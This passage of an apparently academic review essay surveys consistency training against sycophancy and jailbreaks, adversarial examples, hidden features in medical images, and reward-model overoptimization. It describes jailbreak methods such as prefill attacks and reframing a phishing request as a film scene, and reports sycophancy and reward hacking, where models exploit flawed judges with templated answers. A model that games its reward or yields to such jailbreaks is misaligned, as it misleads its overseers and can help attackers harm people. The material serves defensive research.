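For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues trained on harmful requests that a model refused when they were stated plainly but granted when they were disguised. On one test, the output version cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. The table gives averages over two tests of harmful requests and two tests of harmless requests that look harmful.

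| Training of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Activation version | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Output version | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both together | 6.6% | 75.7% |

The output version stopped far more attacks but made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. Those tests contain only 191 prompts, so the size of the difference between the two versions is uncertain. Such refusals are unsurprising, because every training pair ended in a refusal and none showed the model when to help. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless look-alikes with helpful answers would solve the problem, but did not test this. The two versions did about equally well on sycophancy, and the models stayed about as accurate as before on questions without hints.

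### Correcting the model's own responses

The output version trains a model to copy a fixed set of its own responses, recorded before training began. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) argue in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* that models trained this way tend to memorize surface features of the examples. Their on-policy version instead scores the responses the model writes during training. They describe both sycophancy and jailbreaking as failures of invariance, because added content changes a response that should have stayed the same.

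The model in training, called the student, sees the prompt with the hint, $\tilde{x}$, and writes a response. A frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, sees the plain prompt $x$ and computes how likely it would have been to write the same thing. For each token $y_t$ of the response, the training signal is

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

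where $\pi_\theta$ gives the student's probabilities, $\pi_T$ the teacher's, and $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. Training lowers the average of this difference over the student's own responses. Suppose the student answers A with a probability of 60% after the hint, while the teacher, without the hint, gives A only 5%. For the answer A the difference is $\log 12$, or about 2.5, and for B it is about −0.9. The average, weighted by how often the student gives each answer, is about 1.1. It reaches zero only when the student's probabilities with the hint equal the teacher's without it.

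On average across three open models, the on-policy version reduced the share of questions on which the model gave the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, while the output version reduced it to 11.2%. A model sometimes picks the same wrong option without the hint. After subtracting those cases, the averages are 9.7% without training, 5.5% with the output version and 2.4% with the on-policy version.

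Han and colleagues also tested the models against an attacker that adapts. They used 15 harmful requests to train another language model to break each defended model, and then gave it up to 40 attempts at each of 83 new requests.

| Model | Requests broken, no defence | Output version | On-policy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

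The paper's abstract credits the output version with a defence rate of 87%, whereas its introduction has the attacker breaking 87% of requests. The detailed results rule out the second reading. The attacker broke an average of 9.6% of requests against the output version, so the defence held for about 90%. (The paper's discussion of the results gives even lower success rates for the two Qwen models, about 12% and 4%.)

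One of the zeros in the table is misleading because the model lost most of its usefulness along with its vulnerability. After output training on jailbreaks, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 90.6% to 6.8%, whereas after on-policy training it was 88.4%. But on-policy training cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 80.8% to 59.2%, which is not the "minimal" loss described in the paper's title and is hardly better than the 57.4% it scored after output training.

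### Other places to enforce consistency

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added two more internal versions. One matches the model's attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others, across the plain and altered prompts. It compares each token's weights using a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The other matches activations in the blocks that process each token separately between the attention steps. Both reduced sycophancy more than the output version did.

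The internal versions did worse on two other problems. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's response, such as "Yes, absolutely", and the model continues from there. Output training removed the effect of these attacks on harmful requests, while the internal versions received almost no useful training signal. Gautam and colleagues also studied Gemma 3 27B, which tends to write distressed responses after a user repeatedly rejects its work. Output training nearly eliminated this behaviour, but all three internal versions made it worse. Making a model's internal states more alike across prompts therefore does not reliably improve its behaviour.

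### Right hints lose their influence too

The sycophancy tests by Irpan and colleagues and by Han and colleagues used only wrong hints. But users are sometimes right, and a model that has learned to judge hints should still benefit from the correct ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested whether trained models do, using two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the output, activation and attention versions with a fourth method, rate matching, which rewards a model for choosing the hinted option about as often with the hint as without it.

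All four methods used the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, with the hint always placed before the question. Gupta and colleagues then took questions that a model got wrong on its own and added a hint naming either the right answer or another wrong one. The second and third columns of the table show how often the model chose the hinted option before and after training. The last three columns cover questions that the model could answer unaided, and show how much of the influence of wrong hints the training removed for hints in different positions.

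| Model and method | Follows a right hint | Follows a wrong hint | Removed: hint before the question | Removed: just after the options | Removed: end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, output | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 95.1% | 40.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemma, activation | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 92.0% | 12.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemma, attention | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 91.2% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| Gemma, rate matching | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 92.4% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
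| Llama, output | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% | 72.0% | −15.2% | −20.7% |
| Llama, activation | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% | 92.5% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| Llama, attention | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% | 92.0% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama, rate matching | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% | 97.3% | 74.7% | 61.5% |

Every method reduced the influence of right hints about as much as that of wrong ones. The training also protected less well when the hint was in a different position. After training with the output version, Llama followed wrong hints at the end of the prompt more often than before.

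Hints near the end of the prompt are more influential before training, which might explain why they are harder to suppress. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared only hints that the original model had followed about equally often. For Llama, activation training still removed 82% of the influence of hints placed before the answer options, but 17% for hints placed after them. For Gemma, most of the advantage after the options that makes rate matching look like an exception in the table came from a habit of answering D, since a model that usually answers D will seem to resist any hint that names another letter.

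When Gupta and colleagues varied the position of the hints during training, the output version protected better against hints at the end of the prompt. But on Llama this halved the protection against hints before the question, and it did not help either model tell right hints from wrong ones.

A few attention heads, the units that carry information from one token to another, normally pass the hint on to the answer. Training left this pathway in place, and the remaining errors still depended mostly on it. Gupta and colleagues corrected 60% to 91% of these errors by resetting the heads to their values without the hint, compared with at most 12% when they reset randomly chosen heads.

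### Why ignoring the hint gives the lowest loss

All these versions compare some quantity $f$, such as the model's answer probabilities or its activations, with and without the hint:

$$D\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{hint}}),\; f_{\theta_0}(x_{\text{plain}})\big)$$

$D$ measures the difference between the two and is smallest when they are equal. The second term stays the same whatever the hint says, so a model minimizes the loss by responding as if the hint were absent. The formula does not account for whether the hint is right, so if the model was wrong without the hint, following a correct one raises the loss.

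A numerical example shows what this can cost. Suppose a question has four options, and a model gives the correct one, C, a probability of 30%. A user who is right 80% of the time says the answer is C. If that user's mistakes are spread evenly over the other options, the probability of C should rise to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2/3} \approx 0.84$$

Consistency training pulls it back to 0.30.

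The hints in the training data were also unreliable. Only 239 of the 1,213 hints (about 20%) were right, while picking one of four options at random would be right 25% of the time. In 144 of those 239 cases, Gemma's recorded response without the hint disagreed with the hint, so the output version trained the model to reject a correct suggestion.

Gupta and colleagues tried to fix this in the output version with two variants. One set the targets with the calculation above, treating hints as 80% reliable. The other used the correct answers to repair or discard bad targets. Both preserved more of the influence of right hints but removed less of the influence of wrong ones. This may be hard to avoid with hints such as "I believe the answer is B". Unless a model has some information about the answer or the speaker's reliability, it has no basis for treating right and wrong hints differently. A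 different objective might do better. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment that rewarded models for correct answers and gave them hints that were right half the time. Those models still performed well when the hint was right.

### Who decides what is irrelevant

Consistency training needs few labels, but someone still has to choose the pairs of prompts. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that people select the plain prompts and decide how to alter them. A developer who pairs two prompts asserts that the difference between them should not affect the response.

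*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) includes a questionable pair of prompts. In the plain prompt, a user with a small emergency fund asks whether to leave it in a savings account. The altered prompt adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for higher returns, and training teaches the model to answer as if the user hadn't said this. The pair was meant for models that had learned to give reckless financial advice, and caution about an emergency fund is sensible. But a financial adviser would normally want to know how much risk a client accepts, and a model that learned to ignore this in general would give worse advice.

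Han and colleagues give a jailbreak as an example. The plain prompt asks for a phishing script, and the altered one asks for a film scene in which a scammer approaches a victim. The output-trained model wrote the scene and the on-policy model refused, which Han and colleagues count as the success. As with the novelist's poison scene, the right response depends on whether a real scammer could use the dialogue. Pairing the two prompts in training rules out that question by treating the film as irrelevant.

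The same procedure can also make a model notice something it would otherwise miss. In another experiment by Han and colleagues, the teacher's prompt included a safety fact, such as that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, and the student's prompt omitted it. Training then pushed the student to mention the danger without a reminder. Whether consistency training teaches a model to ignore something or to notice it depends on which prompt the developer gives the teacher.

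### Starting from good behaviour

The model is trained to reproduce its response to the plain prompt, so it also learns any fault in that response. A model that wrongly answers 5 to the plain sum would learn to answer 5 even when the user suggests 4. Irpan and colleagues guarded against this in their jailbreak experiments by keeping only requests that the model refused when they were put plainly.

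Factual questions are harder to filter without knowing the answers. In the output version that Gupta and colleagues tested, 45% of Gemma's recorded answers and 53% of Llama's were correct, so about half of the examples taught a model to keep giving a wrong answer.

Africa and Mani trained open models to misbehave in one of four ways and then applied seven consistency methods, including the output and activation versions. The other five enforce consistency in different ways, such as by training a model on whichever of several responses it is most confident in. Sycophancy rose more often than it fell, declining in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. Reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, usually declined. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens faults that are stable across prompts and weakens those that appear only under some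 conditions.

Further tests by Gupta and colleagues suggest that much of the decline came from retraining a model on its own responses. They trained models on the models' own recorded answers, with no hints in the prompts. On Gemma, this produced two-thirds of the output version's reduction in following wrong hints of the kind that version was trained on. On Llama, it made the model follow hints more often.

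## Real features that people cannot see

Training a model to ignore what people ignore makes sense only if people's judgment of which inputs count as the same is the right standard, as premise 1 claims. Elsayed and colleagues objected that some questions have correct answers that people don't reliably give. This objection matters more if images contain patterns that people cannot see but that help predict the right answer, because a model that ignored those patterns would lose real information.

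### Useful features, robust and non-robust

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that such patterns are a main cause of adversarial vulnerability. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as how furry an animal looks. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ for a cat and $-1$ for a dog, and scale $f$ to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

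$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker makes the worst allowed change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Suppose furriness has an average of 0.8 in the first formula, and an attacker can lower it by 0.3. The average is still 0.5, so furriness is robust. If a faint texture has an average of 0.6 but an attacker can lower it by 1.5, the average becomes −0.9, and the texture points to the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both kinds of feature.

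To find out whether non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else could help.

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target label for each training photograph, either at random or by a fixed rule that, for example, turns every bird into a cat and every cat into a deer.
3. Change the photograph slightly until the network gives it the target label.
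4. Store the altered photograph with the target label, which looks like a mistake to a person.
5. Train a second network on these pairs alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader categories.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
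| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, targets from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule gives the stricter test because it labels every altered cat "deer", so a network that learned from visible shapes would call the test cats deer and score close to zero. The second network was right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned a good deal from the faint patterns that the attack added. Those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of deer.

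This would also explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar photographs learn similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images. The better an architecture learned from those images, the more often attacks computed on a ResNet-50 fooled ordinary networks of that architecture.

An attacked photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the network's answer of "deer" is wrong whether or not human perception is the standard. The faint pattern is evidence of a deer only because the two normally occur together, and the attacker breaks that connection by adding the pattern to a photograph of a cat. The experiment does show that the repair has a drawback, because a network that learns to ignore the pattern also loses evidence that helped it classify unaltered photographs.

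### The price in accuracy

Ilyas and colleagues study this cost in a mathematical model where the measurements of an image follow bell curves. A small example shows how it works. Suppose a visible measurement averages $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. A faint one averages $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The faint measurement is more reliable, because its averages are two standard deviations from zero instead of one. If the two vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each by its average divided by its variance, which gives the score

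$$1 \cdot x_{\text{visible}} + 40 \cdot x_{\text{faint}}$$

and answers "cat" when the score is positive. An attacker who can change each measurement by 0.2 barely affects the visible one but reverses the faint one.

| Measurements used | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Visible only | 84.1% | 78.8% |
| Both | 98.7% | 7.6% |

In the model that Ilyas and colleagues analyse, adversarial training makes a classifier treat faint measurements as noisier than they are, and so give them less weight. Stronger attacks in training increase this effect. A classifier does not always have to lose accuracy to become robust. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, although ordinary training finds an accurate one that is easy to attack.

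### Features, bugs and artefacts

Some adversarial changes carry no useful information. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed an attack to fool one network $f$ while ten others, $f_i$, trained from different random starts, kept giving the correct label $y$. With $t$ as the target label, the attack minimizes

$$L(f, x, t) + \underset{i}{\text{average}}\; L(f_i, x, y)$$

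The new attack fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but caused the same error in a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary attack. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment. Networks trained on ordinary attacks labeled 23.7% of test photographs correctly, while those trained on the new attacks labeled 2.5% correctly. The networks trained on the new attacks followed the false rule 75.9% of the time, for example by calling birds cats, so they had learned from the visible shapes.

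Nakkiran also produced vulnerability in a task that, he argues, has no non-robust features. A network had to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple rule would withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. But when a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted almost all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to alter its answer on nearly every test image. Stopping the training early gave a robust network.

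Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Their position requires only that some do, since networks would then remain vulnerable even if the other faults were fixed. They also noted that Nakkiran's changes did not transfer to other networks and that a new network learned nothing useful from them, as their account of transfer predicts.

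Two other replies concern what the second network learned from. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) calculated that when targets are random, visible features that the attack shifts slightly could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy. This explanation works less well for the fixed rule, where visible features point to the wrong label. Eric Wallace argued that the second network was copying the first, which had learned from correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but answer that only non-robust features could have passed the information on, according to *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (Buckner, 2020).

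In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ask whether these features also help networks that learn without labels. They made two sets of CIFAR-10 images, one keeping the features an ordinary network uses and the other keeping those an adversarially trained network uses. They trained networks on each set with labels and in three ways without labels, which were matching altered views of the same image, filling in hidden patches and removing noise. They then trained a simple classifier to name the objects from each network's representation.

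Li and colleagues express each result as a share of the accuracy that the same kind of training reaches on ordinary photographs. The lowest share across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. They report 0.854 and 0.823, respectively, for the original experiments, which used only training with labels. Attacks transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training.

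Li and colleagues apply a stricter standard than usefulness for a single task. A pattern that helps to identify deer in new photographs carries information about deer, even if a network trained to fill in hidden patches never learns it. They also used the images with matched features, not the relabelled ones, so their result does not explain how a network trained on false labels classified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. But it does make it less likely that any good learner would discover non-robust features.

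Buckner suggests that some of these features may be artefacts, which are regular patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world, rather than noise or properties of the objects. An artefact can predict something reliably and still lead to false conclusions. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, and a listener who doesn't know why may conclude that the horn itself changed. Someone who understands the effect can use it to measure speed, as weather forecasters do.

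Whether a pattern is an unwanted artefact can also depend on its use. When smooth waves approximate a signal with a sudden jump, their sum overshoots next to the jump, however many waves are added. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there. Buckner points out that the overshoot might help someone timing a heartbeat but mislead someone measuring its voltage to set a pacemaker.

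Buckner thinks some features that people cannot see are real rather than artefacts. Many animals have four kinds of colour sensor and can see differences in a bird's plumage that most people cannot. He recommends separating such features from artefacts by applying several different methods to the same data and trusting a pattern more if it appears each time. The comparison by Li and colleagues is close to such a test, and non-robust features did poorly in it.

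### Sex from a photograph of the retina

Medical images can show that a network is right where people are wrong, when the labels don't come from people looking at the images. CIFAR-10 can hardly show this, because people labelled its photographs. A patient's sex, for example, is in their records, but doctors can't tell it from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) cites evidence that eye specialists do no better than chance at this task.

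Poplin and colleagues reported in 2018 that a network could identify a person's sex from a photograph of the retina with an AUC of 0.97. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen man's photograph as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman's, so guessing gives 0.5. In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had replicated the result.

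Later work confirmed that the signal exists but found it weaker in some settings. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, used 175,825 photographs from UK Biobank, a large health study. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* (2024) gives their model's AUC as 0.93 and its accuracy as 86.5%, which fell to 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere. The drop may mean that some of what the model learned was peculiar to UK Biobank, but differences between the patients could also explain it. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, studied a mixed group of hospital patients and reached an AUC of 0.80 from photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans.

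People can name some of the features that the networks detect. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023) describes a simple statistical model that predicted sex from measurements of retinal photographs, such as the angles of blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) and the colour around it. Its AUC was 0.779 in young adults. People can see each of these properties when they measure it, so a doctor's failure to tell sex at a glance shows only that nobody had learned to combine them, not that the information is beyond human understanding.

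### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In chess, both players can see the whole board, and the result of a game provides a check on their moves that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in the program that human players lacked.

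They represent an idea as a direction $v$ in the network's activations. If $z_t^+$ are the activations at step $t$ of the line of play that AlphaZero prefers, and $z_t^-$ those in a line it rejects, they look for the simplest direction that is always at least as strong in the preferred line:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \;\text{ for all } t$$

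The researchers kept a direction only if positions illustrating it helped another program learn, and if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. In one such position, most players would continue an attack near the enemy king with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and regroups on the other side of the board, which looks too slow but is the only plan that keeps the advantage.

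Four leading grandmasters solved puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves and then tried new puzzles. Their scores rose by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points, according to the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023). With only 36 to 48 puzzles per player, the smallest gain amounts to three puzzles at most. Schut and colleagues compared the players with their own earlier scores, so practice may also have helped. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, which is probably the better move, but matching it doesn't show that a player would win more games. Still, the results suggest that people can learn some knowledge that only a machine had before.

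It is unclear how much more there is to teach. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human ideas, such as control of the centre, from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. So a network can play well even when its deeper representations are less like human ones, much as some image models at the low end of the U-shaped relation learned well despite being unlike people. But weaker traces of human ideas in the deeper layers don't show that new, teachable ideas have replaced them.

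### Four policies for hidden features

These cases suggest four policies for features that people do not notice. A model could ignore whatever people ignore, use any feature that predicts the answer, defer to people only where their judgment defines the right label, or defer to people who have instruments and time to investigate.

A third kind of case is needed to tell the policies apart. Suppose a network learns to detect pneumonia from lung scans taken at two hospitals. At the first, 80% of the patients scanned have pneumonia, and at the second 20%. Each scanner leaves a faint pattern that identifies the hospital. One patient's lungs look healthy enough to make pneumonia three times less likely. If the scan came from the first hospital, the odds of pneumonia are

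$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{4}{3}$$

or a probability of 57%. The hidden pattern has improved the estimate, since without it the network would start from even odds and arrive at 25%. Now a third hospital buys the first hospital's type of scanner, but only 20% of its patients have pneumonia. The correct probability for the same lungs is about 8%, while the network still gives 57%. A test on new patients from the original two hospitals would not reveal the problem.

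| Policy | Photograph of a cat | Retinal scan, to predict sex | Lung scan with a hospital cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore whatever people ignore | More robust, less accurate | Little better than guessing | Less accurate at the original hospitals, but safe from the scanner error |
| Use any feature that predicts | Most accurate on ordinary photographs, easy to attack | Accurate, but a doctor cannot check the answer by looking | Accurate until the link between scanner and disease changes |
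| Defer where people's judgment defines the label | Same as the first policy | Same as the second policy | Same as the second policy, so the cue remains |
| Defer to people with instruments and time | Same as the first policy, at greater expense | Keeps what people can measure and loses the rest for now | Removes the cue if investigators find it |

The first policy is reasonable for the cat, because the task is to name what people see and an attacker can forge the faint patterns. It lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, as adversarial training does. For the retina, however, it discards nearly all the information that makes the task possible.

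The second policy gets the most from each dataset but leaves people unable to check individual answers. If a retinal model changes its answer after an invisible alteration, a doctor cannot tell which answer was right. Records can show how often the model is right, but not whether somebody has tampered with a new patient's image.

The third policy handles the cat and the retina well. It also answers the objection that Elsayed and colleagues raised, since it uses human judgment only where there is no better source for the answer. But it doesn't exclude the hospital cue. Whether a patient has pneumonia depends on the patient's lungs, not on how people read a scan, so the policy allows any pattern that predicts it. The policy also needs to require that a feature keep working when the hospital, the scanner or the mix of patients changes.

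Under the fourth policy, investigators can check this by training a second model to identify the hospital from the scan, testing the first model at hospitals it has never seen, and asking whether a pattern has any plausible connection with the disease. They must judge whether a difference matters, not just whether they can detect it. Anyone could see the changes to the panda image with enough magnification, but those changes don't affect whether it shows a panda.

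This takes time, and it can discard good evidence. Doctors who accepted only the retinal measurements they could name would have had an AUC of about 0.78, compared with the 0.80 to 0.97 that networks reached, although the studies covered different patients. Some of that loss may be temporary, as the grandmasters' progress suggests. Buckner considers the possibility that people will never understand some predictive features, and proposes weighing that drawback against merits such as precision and accuracy.

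For most tasks, the best choice is probably to combine the third policy with the checks from the fourth. Human judgment is then the standard for the cat photograph, medical records or later diagnoses are the standard for the scans, and investigators look for cues that will fail elsewhere. Premise 1 is therefore sound for naming everyday objects but too broad as a general rule. The fourth policy, like theories that define value by what idealized judges would approve, is hard to apply because nobody can consult people who have unlimited time and perfect instruments. In practice, someone has to decide when the investigation is thorough enough.

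## Defining values by human judgment: how far the parallel holds

Nobody can check whether a compromise was fair or a risk was worth taking in the way that doctors can check a lung scan against a later diagnosis. Developers who want a model to act on such values usually ask people to judge its behaviour, then train it towards what those people approve of. This resembles the image cases in structure. People's responses define the target, a model learns to predict those responses from a sample, and a search then finds inputs on which the model and the people disagree.

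The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers, $y$ and $y'$, to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score $\hat r$ that predicts their choice:

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat r(y) - \hat r(y'))}}$$

If one answer scores 2 points higher than another, the reward model predicts that 88% of people will prefer it. Developers then train a language model to write answers with high scores. The training itself searches for answers that the reward model overrates, so no attacker is needed. For this reason, Salvatore and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a warm-up problem for alignment.

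| Classifying images | Learning values |
|---|---|
| An attacker alters a photograph of a dog until the network confidently answers "cat" | Training finds an answer that the reward model rates highly and people would rate poorly |
| The network still answers "3" after the 3 has become a 5 | The reward model gives two medical answers the same score, although one recommends a dangerous dose |
| A network responds to a faint pattern that people cannot see | An action has a consequence that the judge cannot detect |

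A reward model that scores an answer too highly or fails to penalize a dangerous dose has mispredicted the human judge, and asking the judge again can expose the mistake. But if a consequence is hidden from the judge, even a reward model that predicted every human judgment perfectly would fail to account for it.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

Comparing a reward model with people throughout training would take a great many human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. Smaller reward models learned from its choices. The researchers then generated $n$ answers to each prompt and kept the one that a smaller model scored highest. As $n$ grew, the large model's score for the chosen answers rose and then fell, following

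$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's ordinary ones. If, for illustration, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the score peaks at 1 when $n$ is about 150 and falls to 0.75 when $n$ is about 22,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall.

Ordinary random errors would not cause the fall in true quality. Suppose a small model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true scores and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average then has an expected true score 2 points above average, and one that scores 6 points above has an expected true score 3 points above. More searching still improves true quality, but only by half as much as it raises the model's score. For true quality to fall, the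 errors must behave differently, for example by being largest on the answers that the search favours.

An imperfect reward model therefore doesn't have to fail. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that rates every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers perfectly, so optimizing against it does no harm.

More human comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a simplified case where the true scores of all possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that the average gain over ordinary answers cannot exceed

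$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the largest KL divergence that developers allow, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, allowing more divergence no longer raises the limit. The independence assumption is pessimistic because under it, comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third, whereas real reward models generalize.

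Even so, real reward models followed a similar curve. Aouad and colleagues trained them on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The best gain grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which increases by only about 40% over that range. A curve based on $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

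Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar rise and fall when a language model judged each answer against a list of criteria, a common way to train models on tasks without checkable answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge scored its answers to a separate set of questions. The score given by the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score given by the training judge kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

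A constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rose. The stronger judge's errors might have changed as the answers changed, but the answers had also become more uniform and template-like. Yang and colleagues describe how this could happen with a criterion such as "well-organized", which a model can satisfy by starting every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the content. A judge that accepts this is over-invariant, because its score stays the same when the content gets worse.

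Leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step reduced the fall on science questions from 21.5 points to 18.0 and 16.4, respectively. In another remedy, which resembles adversarial training, developers collect new human judgments of the answers that training has produced and retrain the reward model on them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this slows the problem but that each round helps less. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the problem persists even without a separate reward model.

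Gao, Aouad and Yang and their colleagues used a model in place of the human judge in their experiments. The results show that optimizing for a learned score can make it diverge from the judge's assessments, but not how quickly this happens when the judges are people.

### Misreading what someone wants

An AI system can also misunderstand people because they see a situation differently than it does. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values. A young child may think that a tall glass holds more juice than a wide one with the same amount in it. If the child objects to a fair division, an adult who doesn't realize this could mistake the objection for greed.

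Rane and colleagues also cite work on adversarial images, in which networks trained to resist attack give explanations that people find easier to interpret. The researchers take this to suggest that more human-like concepts protect a network. But this is weak evidence, because adversarial training could have produced both the resistance and the more interpretable explanations.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) make a more direct argument in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. They study inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. In one example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard she can reach only through an unlocked building, but she thinks the building is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude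 that she prefers the restaurant.

The standard method estimates only her preferences $R$ from her path $\zeta$. Rane and colleagues also estimate $\tilde T$, her own understanding of where each step can lead:

$$P(R, \tilde T \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde T)\, P(R, \tilde T)$$

Suppose the observer starts with even odds on Alice's preference and thinks that someone who knows about the door goes to their preferred place 95% of the time. If the observer assumes that Alice knows, her trip makes it 95% likely that she prefers fast food. If the observer allows a 50% chance that she doesn't know, in which case she would go to the restaurant whatever her preference, the probability is 65%.

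The cost of ignoring her beliefs has an upper limit. If the observer plans on her behalf, the plans made with and without an estimate of her beliefs can differ in value by at most

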